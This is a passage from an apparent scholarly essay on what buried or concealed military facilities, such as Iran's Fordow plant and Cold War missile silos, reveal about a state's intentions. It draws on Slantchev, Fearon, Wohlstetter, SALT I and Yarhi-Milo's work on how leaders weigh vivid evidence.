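Iran's behaviour in November 2009 suggests that the extra penalty was small by then. On 27 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution pressing Iran to clarify the plant's purpose and history, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. Two days later Iran announced that it would build ten more enrichment plants. It was already under Security Council sanctions, so another rebuke would have done it little further harm.

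Many Western commentators thought the announcement was a boast. Barzashka took it seriously in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10*, and she and Oelrich expected the new plants to be small and buried like Fordow. She accepted that the plants would make Iran more capable of a breakout. But if Iran declared them, inspectors would be present, and Iran could hardly use the plants to make bomb material without first expelling the inspectors. Declared plants would therefore be of little use for a sneak-out, even if they were deep underground.

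### Why a determined state might leave no tunnel to find

The Bayesian example assumed that most bomb-seekers bury their plants. Slantchev (2009), in *Feigning Weakness*, gives a reason why some would avoid visible preparations. His main case is China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 American officials judged that China was unlikely to fight, partly because it had made no obvious preparations, such as readying Beijing for air raids. In late November American commanders thought they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", but China had moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea, marching them over mountain roads and hiding them from aircraft by day. These troops defeated the American-led offensive.

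China wanted to keep American forces away from its border, so on the usual theory of costly signals it should have shown its strength. Slantchev argues that a strong state has two conflicting aims. It wants its rival to believe it is strong so that it can get a better deal. But if bargaining fails, it would rather fight a rival that underestimated it and did not prepare.

In Slantchev's model, one state makes a demand, and its rival either accepts or fights. A rival that fights can prepare first, which is worth the cost only against a strong opponent. Suppose preparation costs 0.15, as a share of what the two are fighting over, and raises the rival's chance of winning by 0.05 against a weak opponent and 0.25 against a strong one. The rival then prepares only if it thinks its opponent is more likely strong than weak. If the rival initially puts the chance of a strong opponent at 0.6, then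 in the equilibrium Slantchev describes, a strong state makes the same modest demand as a weak one two-thirds of the time. A rival that sees a modest demand lowers its estimate to one half and does not prepare. Slantchev concludes that the absence of a costly signal is not safe evidence of weakness.

His model is about demands in a crisis and should be applied to buildings with some care, but the incentive is similar. A mountain tunnel attracts satellite surveillance, and a rival that finds one can start working on weapons to reach it. A determined bomb-seeker might therefore prefer an ordinary-looking building above ground. If only 60 per cent of bomb-seekers bury their plants, the same share as among fuel producers in the dangerous region, the observer's estimate stays at 0.3 whether the plant is in a tunnel or in the open. Seeing a plant in the open would then lose most of the reassurance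 shown in the table's last column.

Hiding can also serve a state that only wants to defend itself. Slantchev applies his argument to secret defensive alliances, which are puzzling because an alliance can't deter an enemy that hasn't heard of it. He argues that publicity would lead the enemy to arm or find allies of its own, so a state may give up some deterrence to be better placed if war comes. An undisclosed backup plant would work in much the same way, since an attacker who didn't know about Fordow would plan a raid only on Natanz.

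A state gains less from concealment when its rival is already on guard. In Slantchev's model, strong states feign weakness less often when the rival would suffer more from being caught unprepared, because such a rival takes precautions anyway. After 2002, Western intelligence agencies were already looking for a second Iranian plant, so Iran could expect to gain less from hiding one, whatever it was for.

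### Why not bury it and invite the inspectors?

The most serious objection to the view that fear explains everything is that a state with nothing to hide could bury a plant as deep as it liked, report it on the first day and let inspectors count the centrifuges. Barzashka and Oelrich were more sympathetic than most to the insurance argument, but they still thought that openness with the IAEA would do more to prevent an attack than "equivocal hardening and dispersal". Iran's own conduct strengthens the objection, because it reported its underground laboratory project at Isfahan while it was still keeping quiet about Fordow.

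The usual reply is that inspection can help an attacker. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) develops this reply into a theory of why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In its model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to check that it isn't. The checks have to be thorough enough that cheating would probably be caught, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack, or to arm itself, than to keep to the agreement. If the inspecting state needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, no agreement is possible, even though both would be better off with one.

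When inspections would reveal nothing of military value, some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Refusing inspection is therefore suspicious to the extent that inspection would have been safe, so an observer has to ask what else the inspectors would have seen.

Proponents' best example is Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding weapons programmes but also for guarding Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons,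 though some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might fear for his safety.

States may also refuse inspection because they have too little to show. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections partly because they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had fallen, a shortage that a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The theory gives Iran's case only limited support. Coe and Vaynman think that enrichment plants are relatively safe to inspect, because they are large, few in number and hard to disguise. They see the danger in opening military bases, where inspectors could pick up targeting information. They use this difference to explain the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers, which provided for close monitoring of centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Fordow was an enrichment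 plant next to a military base, so Iran had some reason for caution. But it let inspectors into every part of the plant within five weeks of its letter, so it can't have expected a visit to do much damage.

Fear of attack is better at explaining why Iran kept quiet about the plant before September 2009. Information that a state gives the IAEA about a plant is likely to become public. The agency marked its November report "For official use only" but released it to the public eleven days later. The report gave the plant's distance from Qom, its planned number of centrifuges and the state of construction.

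The journalist Gareth Porter argued in an article for ZNetwork that Iran cannot have counted on keeping the Fordow site secret, because an exile group had drawn attention to it at a press conference in December 2005 and Iran must have assumed that satellites were watching it. He was defending Iran against the charge that it had planned a secret bomb plant. But if he is right, Iran also loses the innocent explanation for its silence, that it was protecting the site from attack, because its enemy already knew about the site.

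Porter's own evidence suggests that fear of attack could explain Iran's silence about Fordow. According to ElBaradei's memoir, which Porter cites, an American official said on 24 September that Washington had not told the IAEA about the plant earlier because it "had not been sure of the nature of the facility". Iran's military had hundreds of tunnels, and an attacker can't bomb them all. As long as nobody knew which one would hold centrifuges, silence gave the plant some protection, whether it was meant to enrich uranium for fuel or for a bomb.

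Fear of attack gives fuel producers a reason to hide a plant, so secrecy is weaker evidence of a weapons purpose, but it is still evidence. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of bomb-seekers and 30 per cent of fuel producers would hide a plant, so secrecy raised the probability of a weapons purpose from 50 to 75 per cent. If fear of attack increased the share of fuel producers who would hide one to 60 per cent, the probability would be 60 per cent. It would stay at 50 per cent only if fuel producers were as likely as bomb-seekers to hide a plant. That is hard to believe of states that must report the plant before uranium arrives and that lose trade and trust if someone else reports it first.

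Later events have made the worry about inspections look more reasonable. In 2015 the political scientist Austin Long argued that even people who wanted to bomb Iran should support the nuclear deal, because it would make military action more effective (Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, *Austin Long weighs in on Iran deal*). An Iranian official could have cited his argument as a reason to keep inspectors out.

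In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA says inspectors had verified Iran's most highly enriched uranium only days before the first strikes. Iranian officials accused the agency of passing on sensitive details that led to the targeting of military sites and the killing of scientists (Morning Star, *Iran suspends co-operation with UN nuclear watchdog*, 2025). In July Iran's president signed a law barring inspectors until the "security" of the nuclear sites was guaranteed (Stockdale, *Iran orders suspension of cooperation with UN nuclear agency*, 2025). A year later Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran had agreed to inspections again (The Washington Post, *Vance says Iran agrees to nuclear inspections, as under Obama deal*, 2026).

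The attackers probably didn't need the inspectors' help, at least for Fordow. Before inspectors first visited in 2009, several governments had given the IAEA detailed information about the plant's design, which the inspectors found to be accurate. The strikes count against the advice that openness protects a plant better than burying it, since inspectors were still working in Iran when the bombing began, and Osirak had been under safeguards too. But the strikes don't show that a plant making only reactor fuel would have been in the same danger, because by June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the 5 per cent it had promised for Fordow in 2009.

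## The case that what is buried decides the meaning: missile silos and enrichment plants

Fear of attack may lead a state to bury an enrichment plant, and the same fear led the United States to put its long-range missiles underground in the 1960s. Many American strategists thought the silos made war less likely. If they were right, burial does not always signal hostile intent, and a rival should ask what is buried and what the owner could do with it after an attack.

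### Why exposed missiles invite attack

The reasoning comes largely from Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), which *Foreign Affairs* published the following January, he argued that a state's nuclear weapons deter an attack only if the state can strike back after the attack has landed. Strategists call weapons that can do this a second-strike force. Most writers on defence at the time assumed that a major war was already nearly impossible, because each side had nuclear weapons that could destroy the other.

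Forces on open bases were cheap to destroy. A squadron of heavy bombers and its supporting aircraft might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and one Soviet missile costing about $16 million could destroy it. After allowing for misses and failures, Wohlstetter put the attacker's advantage at about ten to one. If both sides had exposed forces, each would know that the other could disarm it by striking first. He compared this to a gun duel in a Western, where a man's only reasonable hope of survival is to shoot first. If both forces could survive an attack, striking first would no longer protect either side, and governments could wait when a warning was unclear.

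Wohlstetter therefore thought that exposed missiles could look more aggressive than protected ones. The United States was about to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, apparently without bomb-resistant shelters. Missiles that could hit Soviet forces by surprise but could not survive a Soviet attack would suggest that their owner meant to fire first. Wohlstetter added that this inference would be wrong about a democracy, but a Soviet planner had little reason to believe him.

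Fearon used the same image of two gunslingers in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and expressed the problem as a formula. Let *p*<sub>f</sub> be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and *p*<sub>s</sub> its chance if its rival does. Let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be what war would cost each side, as a share of what they are disputing. Some division of the stakes will keep both from attacking only if

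*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> < *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

Suppose war would do each side damage worth 0.2 of the stakes. If forces are exposed, striking first might raise a state's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.8. That gap of 0.6 is larger than the combined damage of 0.4, so at least one side will always want to attack. If both sides harden their forces, striking first might raise the chance only from 0.45 to 0.55. The gap is then 0.1, and neither side gains by attacking if the first state has between 0.35 and 0.65 of the stakes. In this example, hardening removes the reason to attack even if neither side learns anything about the other's motives.

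Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage had ever been large enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 put great value on striking first, but he did not find them reasoning that someone would attack whatever settlement they reached. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other disputes harder to settle.

American missiles soon went underground. The first Atlas missiles stood on the surface with little or no protection. Later Atlas models and the Titan I sat in silos, but crews had to load them with liquid oxygen and lift them to the surface before firing. The Minuteman burned solid fuel and flew straight out of its silo. The first ones went on alert in 1962, and the Air Force had 1,000 by 1967.

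Hardened shelters solved only part of the problem. Wohlstetter considered ten bombers in ten scattered shelters, each strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater. If the Soviet Union had 10,000 missiles to fire at them, he put a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million. Surviving the attack was also only one of six hurdles he listed. Among other things, leaders had to be able to order retaliation, and the weapons had to destroy their targets despite any shelters protecting them. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) were still asking whether large numbers of hardened missiles would be enough to make deterrence stable.

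### What a buried enrichment plant protects

A silo protects weapons that its owner already has. An enrichment plant could give a state without nuclear weapons a way to get them, and a rival may be counting on being able to bomb the plant if the state tries. Burying the plant takes that option away.

Fearon's account of preventive war explains why a rival would care. Suppose a state would win a war today with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>, and that from next year its chance will rise to *p*<sub>2</sub> and stay there. It can promise not to exploit its new strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The rival attacks now if

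δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *c* is the rival's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much next year matters compared with this one.

Suppose the stakes are worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. The rising state's chance of winning a war will go from 0.2 to 0.7, and fighting would reduce the rival's payoff by 2. Attacking today gives the rival 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. If the rival waits, the rising state can offer it at most everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year the rising state will be strong enough to leave its rival only 0.1 a year, which is worth 0.9 today. Waiting therefore gives the rival at most 1.9, so it attacks. If the rising state's chance had stayed at 0.2, the rival would have done no worse by keeping the peace.

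In this model, the weakening state attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. Neither state misunderstands the other or wants war for its own sake. Fearon thought the German leaders of 1914 partly fit this pattern because they worried about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, though he thought the worry had only made them more willing to risk war.

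Burying a plant can give a rival a reason to attack before the work is finished, even if the rival doesn't know what the plant is for. Suppose a government thinks a neighbour's plant is equally likely to be for bombs or for fuel. It counts a neighbour's bomb as a loss of 10 and an air raid as a loss of 3, and a raid would have an 80 per cent chance of stopping a bomb programme. Raiding now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 1. If the plant will stay in the open and the government expects to learn its purpose within a year, waiting is better, because the government would then raid only if the plant was for bombs, which is worth 0.5 × (8 − 3) = 2.5. But suppose the neighbour is about to finish burying the plant, and a raid would then have only a 20 per cent chance of working. Even if the plant was for bombs, a later raid would have an expected benefit of 2, less than the loss of 3 from carrying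 it out. Waiting is then worth 0, so the government attacks now.

The government in this example still thinks the odds are even, but it attacks because it will soon lose the chance to wait for evidence. In 2012 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, used the phrase "zone of immunity" for the point at which Iran's nuclear sites would be too well protected for an Israeli raid. A government can have good reason to fear that point without having learned anything about why the owner is digging, and it may easily mistake losing its option to attack for evidence of the owner's aims.

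Secrecy adds a different problem. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that most large, sudden shifts in power follow from a decision to arm. A rival that can see the decision can usually deter it by threatening to attack. But if the state can hide the decision, it may be tempted to arm in secret and present a fait accompli, so the rival may attack on ambiguous evidence. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In their model, the more effective preventive attacks are, the more often states launch them against countries that are not arming. If so, a finished tunnel may protect an innocent state from a mistaken attack by making attacks less effective, and the most dangerous time is during construction.

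Powell (2006) argued that the gun duel and preventive war share a mechanism, a large and rapid shift of power that the two sides cannot settle by bargaining. Silos help to prevent a disarming first strike, which would shift power within an hour, whereas burying an enrichment plant makes it harder to stop a bomb programme that would shift power over months or years.

The contrast depends on timing as well as on equipment. The United States already has nuclear weapons, so if it buried an enrichment plant, nobody would lose a chance to stop it from getting its first bomb. Once a new nuclear state had a usable arsenal, putting its missiles in silos might make its rivalries safer, even if burying its enrichment plant had nearly started a war.

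### Telling protection from preparation

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines when a state can make itself safer without making its neighbours less safe. It argues that this depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. If defence has the advantage and the preparations look different, a state can protect itself and its neighbours can see that it is doing nothing more. The neighbours have most to fear when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of preparation apart.

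In Jervis's terms, secure nuclear forces have much the same effect as a defensive advantage, because nobody gains by firing first even though nobody can block the missiles. A single-warhead missile in a silo, if it is too inaccurate to destroy other silos, is useful mainly for retaliation, and an observer who knows its accuracy can see that. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for either fuel or bombs, so an observer who knows that a plant contains them learns much less about its purpose.

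A defensive appearance can also be misleading. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons, landing on average two miles from their targets, could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. Killing the same share would take about 60 weapons if the city had strong blast shelters, and more than a thousand if it had deep rock shelters. Civilian shelters are among the most defensive things a government can build, but they make retaliation much less frightening. A state that buried both its missiles and its people might believe that it could start a nuclear war and survive. Wohlstetter still favoured some protection for cities, since a war might start by accident.

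### What SALT I allowed and forbade

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One of them, the *Interim Agreement* (1972), barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July. Article IV allowed them to modernise and replace existing launchers, and the agreement did not limit how much they could harden their silos against attack. During the talks, the American delegation even said that later negotiations should reduce threats to the survival of both countries' retaliatory forces.

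The two sides did limit the size of silos. An agreed statement provided that their dimensions "will not be significantly increased", which the negotiators took to mean by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Sidney Graybeal, who had represented the United States on the compliance commission, told a U.S. Senate hearing in 1979 that the Americans had wanted to limit the volume of the missiles themselves, but the Soviet side refused. The Americans settled for limiting silo dimensions, to keep the very large Soviet SS-9 out of holes dug for the smaller SS-11. The limit still left considerable room, since a silo 15 per cent wider has 32 per cent more floor area. The Soviet Union soon deployed the SS-19, which was bigger than the SS-11, and Graybeal said that nobody should have expected the rule to prevent it.

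In Article V, each side promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means", meaning satellites and other remote sensors. The promise covered only concealment that hindered checks on compliance with the agreement, and neither side had to change its existing construction practices. Submarines could still hide at sea, but the American delegation stressed that the rule covered the places where they were fitted out and berthed. The Americans dropped their demand for a ban on land-based mobile missiles but said that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims. They seem to have objected more to a rival hiding how many weapons it had than to its hiding where they were.

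A State Department report of July 1979, printed with the U.S. Senate hearing, describes how the two governments applied these rules. In 1973 the United States noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. Silos built for missiles would have broken the freeze on new launchers. Soviet officials said these were hardened launch-control posts. Further intelligence supported this, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* nevertheless listed the silos among alleged Soviet violations.

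The Soviet Union also objected to American shelters over missile silos, because its satellites could not see what was happening underneath. From 1973, American crews modernising and hardening Minuteman silos worked under prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, much larger than the earlier ones. Between four and twelve silos were covered at any time, each for up to four weeks. The Americans said the shelters only kept the weather out, but reduced their size by almost half and stopped using them in May 1979. The Soviet side had meanwhile taken down a large net over a test silo, after the Americans complained that they could not check the silo's dimensions.

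The United States and the Soviet Union thus accepted, despite their deep distrust, that the other would strengthen its silos, and argued about whether they could observe the work. This is good evidence that rivals can accept hardening if they know what is inside. But SALT I limited things that satellites could count or measure, and satellites cannot show whether a centrifuge is meant to enrich uranium for fuel or for weapons.

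### Buried military works that caused alarm

In 1976 some American analysts read Soviet hardening as a sign of aggression. The director of the CIA had asked outside experts, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, to review the intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet aims. Their report, published as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The team was struck by the scale of Soviet civil defence and the hardening of the command and communications network. It thought these and other programmes might create a threat that would peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

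Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It also said the agencies missed the combined effect of Soviet weapons programmes by judging each one separately. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still recommends both lessons, which are a real problem for anyone who thinks silos are reassuring. Hardened silos make a rivalry more stable if their owner wants to deter an attack, but a government that planned to win a nuclear war would want them too.

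The evidence supported Team B's reading less clearly than its report implied. A state that only wants to retaliate also needs a hardened command network, because a first strike could otherwise prevent it from giving the order. Civil defence is better evidence for Team B's reading, since shelters reduce the damage from the other side's retaliation. But the CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary* found that Soviet efforts to harden and disperse industry were proceeding slowly or not at all, and that the whole programme depended heavily on how much warning there was. Huntington (1977), in *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense*, a memo for the National Security Council, reported that the agencies broadly agreed on the main points, except that the State Department was less concerned about the programme.

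Team B's conclusions may also have reflected how its members were chosen. By its own account, they were picked because they took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The Senate Intelligence Committee later noted that the team represented only one segment of opinion. At a U.S. congressional hearing around the same time, one speaker suspected that the alleged civil defence "asymmetry" was another "gap" like the missile gap of the 1950s, which never materialised.

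American worries about Soviet missiles had a firmer basis. Historians at the U.S. Department of Defense write that new Soviet missiles, with heavy payloads, better accuracy and several separately aimed warheads, were becoming a real threat to Minuteman. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two accurate warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use all 100 missiles to destroy 50 silos. With six, it could destroy all 100 silos with 34 missiles and keep 66 in reserve. The silos are the same in both cases, but the missiles with six warheads make a first strike attractive again. Hardening the silos that hold such missiles still has some benefit, because it reduces the pressure on their owner to fire them before losing them.

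China's silos caused a similar worry about numbers. In the summer of 2021, American researchers studying commercial satellite images found two large silo fields under construction near Yumen and Hami in the north-west, and a third was soon found near Ordos. China had previously had about 20 silos for intercontinental missiles, and the Pentagon later counted at least 300 new ones. Builders had covered many of them with inflatable domes, as American crews had covered Minuteman silos, but the regular spacing of the domes made the fields recognizable. No agreement required China to report the silos or leave them uncovered.

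An attacker that needs two warheads for each silo would have to use 600 on these fields, even if many of the silos were empty. That would help a country worried that an American first strike could wipe out its small arsenal. But if China put a missile with three warheads in every silo, it would have 900 more warheads, which could support a far more ambitious strategy. Either plan could use the same silos, so outsiders would learn more from how many missiles China installs, how accurate they are and how many warheads they carry.

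Russia's underground complex at Yamantau Mountain, in the southern Urals, is harder to judge because outsiders don't know what it is for. The New York Times reported in 1996 that Russia was still building the site, which dated from Soviet times, and Russian officials' explanations ranged from a mine to a shelter for leaders. A wartime command post there might discourage an attack by making retaliation more certain, but it might also persuade leaders that they could survive a war they had started. Outsiders can't judge which effect would be stronger without knowing what the mountain contains.

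The claim that the contents decide the meaning therefore holds up best for silos when outsiders can count the missiles and estimate their accuracy. Knowing the contents of an enrichment plant is not enough, because centrifuges can enrich uranium for either fuel or weapons, and burying them takes away a rival's chance to stop the owner from building a bomb. The rival has reason for alarm whichever the owner wants, so its alarm is poor evidence of the owner's intent.

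## The case that leaders judge by vivid events rather than by costs

In 1979, reports that the Soviet Union had placed a combat brigade in Cuba caused a panic in Washington, which subsided when officials realised that the brigade had been there since 1962. Americans were reacting to their discovery of the brigade, since the Soviet Union had incurred no new cost and gained no new capability that year.

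The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo doubts that leaders judge rivals in the way people who argue about burial usually assume, by asking what a tunnel cost its owner or what it protects. She set out her view in a 2013 article, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, and at greater length in a 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*. If she is right, a tunnel might be good evidence in theory and still have little effect on the people who decide whether to bomb it.

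### Selective attention

Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers infer a rival's long-term aims. According to the capabilities thesis, they watch whether its armed forces are growing or shrinking. According to the behaviour thesis, they watch costly acts other than arming, such as invading a weaker country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding arms treaty. Her own, the selective attention thesis, is that leaders notice different things from intelligence agencies and from one another.

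A leader who already distrusts a rival tends to dismiss even an expensive reassuring act as a trick, or as something the rival had to do for economic reasons. Leaders also have their own theories about what reveals a rival's intentions. Someone who believes that governments start wars to distract from trouble at home will treat unrest in a rival state as a warning, while a colleague who rejects that theory will ignore it. The unrest is an index, in Jervis's sense, only for someone who accepts the theory. Likewise, a tunnel is an index of a weapons purpose only for someone who believes that lawful plants don't need tunnels.

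Leaders also give extra weight to vivid information, meaning what is concrete, emotionally gripping and close at hand. Yarhi-Milo concentrates on two kinds. One is the impression a leader forms of a rival leader in person, from tone of voice and body language as well as words. The other is the rival's response to a "litmus test", an action the leader believes they have asked for as proof of good intentions. She expects personal impressions to matter most when the leader faces few constraints, trusts their own judgment over the bureaucracy's, and has only scarce or contradictory evidence. Leaders tend to neglect weapons counts, which are less vivid, even when the counts are reliable.

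Intelligence agencies spend most of their effort counting a rival's forces, because missiles and divisions can be found and tracked over time. When someone asks an agency about the rival's aims, which are much harder to observe, it relies on what it knows best. The thesis predicts only that an agency will argue from military capabilities, not whether it will be alarmed.

To test these explanations, Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She classified each observer's view of the rival as expansionist, opportunistic or status quo. An opportunistic state wants more power but won't pursue it if it thinks it would lose a lot by trying. She checked whether these views changed when the rival's forces or behaviour changed, and whether the observers cited those changes as their reasons.

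### What leaders noticed in three rivalries

German rearmament in the 1930s should have been an easy case for the capabilities thesis, since Germany went from clear military inferiority to superiority over Britain within a few years. The British Chiefs of Staff did generally judge the danger of war by Germany's readiness for it, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942.

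British ministers paid more attention to what Germany did and what Hitler told them, and they disagreed about both. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, concluded that Germany could not be trusted to keep its agreements. Neville Chamberlain, who became prime minister the following year, still thought that Germany's aims were limited. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain told his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some colleagues gave more weight to Hitler's record of broken promises. Chamberlain changed his mind only in March 1939, when Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia, breaking assurances Hitler had given him personally.

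President Jimmy Carter's advisers were just as divided about the Soviet Union. In early 1978 Soviet and Cuban forces were helping Ethiopia against Somalia. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, suspected that this was part of a larger plan, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were trying to exploit an opportunity. That February Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but did not mention Soviet military capabilities.

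That omission is relevant to burial because Soviet nuclear forces were becoming harder to destroy. American intelligence also estimated that by 1980 or 1981 Soviet forces would be able to destroy about four-fifths of the Minuteman silos. Yet Carter, Brzezinski and Vance did not cite the build-up as a reason for their view of Soviet aims. In one report Brzezinski told Carter that Soviet programmes were going beyond what deterrence required, but added that nobody knew why. He was much more cautious than Team B had been about similar programmes.

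Carter concluded that the Soviet Union was expansionist only after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He said nothing else during his time in office had changed his opinion of Soviet goals so dramatically. The invasion was costly, but Yarhi-Milo argues that it also affected Carter personally. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and believed they had come to understand each other. After the invasion, Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter took as an insult to his intelligence. Vance had the same facts but continued to regard Soviet aims as opportunistic.

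The intelligence agencies also disagreed about Soviet aims, but they argued from different evidence from the leaders. Agencies that thought the Soviet Union was confident in its military strength expected it to become more aggressive, while those that thought it weaker expected more moderation. They rarely mentioned Soviet interventions abroad. Yarhi-Milo also found that their estimates were circular. The agencies made assumptions about Soviet leaders' aims to project Soviet forces, then used the projections as evidence of those aims.

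A decade later, Mikhail Gorbachev took steps that should have reassured almost anyone who judged by costs. The Soviet Union agreed to give up more intermediate-range missiles than the United States, began withdrawing from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. By mid-1988, Ronald Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had changed their minds about Soviet aims. They cited these steps, but Reagan also gave great weight to his four summits with Gorbachev. He was also impressed when people he had privately named to Gorbachev began to receive permits to leave the country. Letting a few people emigrate cost the Soviet Union very little, but Reagan saw it as a response to his own request.

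Until mid-1989, the American intelligence agencies estimated that Gorbachev wanted a pause in the arms competition so that he could rebuild the economy and eventually pay for stronger forces. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defence until late 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs.

Weinberger and Vance are the hardest people in these cases to reconcile with the behaviour thesis. Weinberger dismissed expensive acts of reassurance, Vance dismissed an expensive invasion, and both kept their views after leaving office. The British evidence about intelligence agencies is weaker. The Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff may have written about aircraft and divisions mainly because that was their job.

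### What this predicts for a tunnel

None of these cases concerns a buried facility, and their vivid evidence is mostly meetings and broken promises. Applying the thesis to burial therefore extends it, though in a fairly natural way. Analysts can track a tunnel for years, measuring the entrances and estimating how much rock lies above. To a leader, their reports would be one more set of technical details about a rival. Once the tunnel is exposed, the leader sees a photograph and hears a story of deceit, as happened with the Israeli reactor at Dimona in 1960 and with Fordow in 2009.

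If the thesis holds for tunnels, leaders should become more alarmed when somebody exposes a site, even if the digging finished years earlier. Another twenty metres of rock should matter much more to analysts than to leaders. Leaders should also react more strongly if the site's owner had personally promised that no such site existed, just as Carter and Chamberlain reacted more strongly when they felt deceived.

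The Cuban brigade suggests a limit to this. Its exposure caused alarm but did not change Carter's or Vance's view of Soviet intentions. Brzezinski, who already thought the Soviet Union expansionist, took it as further proof. An exposed tunnel might likewise make everyone anxious for a few weeks but convince only those who already suspected a bomb programme. The invasion of Afghanistan was also vivid, but unlike the brigade, it was a large, new use of force.

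The circular reasoning in the Soviet estimates could easily recur with a tunnel. Suppose analysts see a new tunnel on a military base and can't tell what is inside. Because they think the state wants a bomb, they list the tunnel as a probable enrichment site. A year later, someone counts the state's probable enrichment sites and concludes that it must want a bomb. The tunnel now looks like independent support for the original suspicion, even though analysts listed it as an enrichment site because of that suspicion.

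If the thesis is right, a state with a lawful plant to protect could benefit from reporting it before digging begins. Other governments would then receive a dull technical document, and there would be nothing to expose later. The tunnel would be just as deep and cost just as much, but leaders might react very differently. Opening the plant to inspectors later could also help, particularly if a rival leader had asked for it, because that leader might then think the state had passed a test. Opening it would be less likely to persuade someone like Weinberger.

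### Experiments on hawks and doves

Archives show what leaders wrote, but costs may still have influenced a leader who left them out of a memo. In an experiment, researchers can change the signal and see whether people's judgments change with it. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran such an experiment in a survey of members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They tested Fearon's two kinds of signal, sunk costs and tied hands.

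Both kinds of signal made the legislators and members of the public more likely to think that a state would stand firm, which counts against any claim that leaders ignore costs altogether. But how credible the legislators found the signals varied with their general outlook on foreign policy rather than with their military or political experience.

The Knesset experiment was about resolve, meaning whether a state will carry out a threat. A rival looking at a buried plant usually wants to know the owner's aims instead. Yoder thinks peaceful aims are harder to signal than resolve, partly because observers may not know which issue an act concerns. A state that tunnels into a mountain might be responding to one neighbour's air force, while another neighbour assumes that the tunnel concerns its own security.

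*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme. The people most likely to revise their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so the costly signals moved people's beliefs further apart.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is surprising. Suppose a hawk thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Iran is hostile, and a dove thinks the chance is 20 per cent. Both believe that 90 per cent of peaceful states would sign such a deal, but only 30 per cent of hostile ones would. If Iran signs, then by Bayes' rule the hawk's estimate should fall to 57 per cent and the dove's to 8 per cent. The hawk's estimate should fall further, narrowing the gap between them from 60 points to 49.

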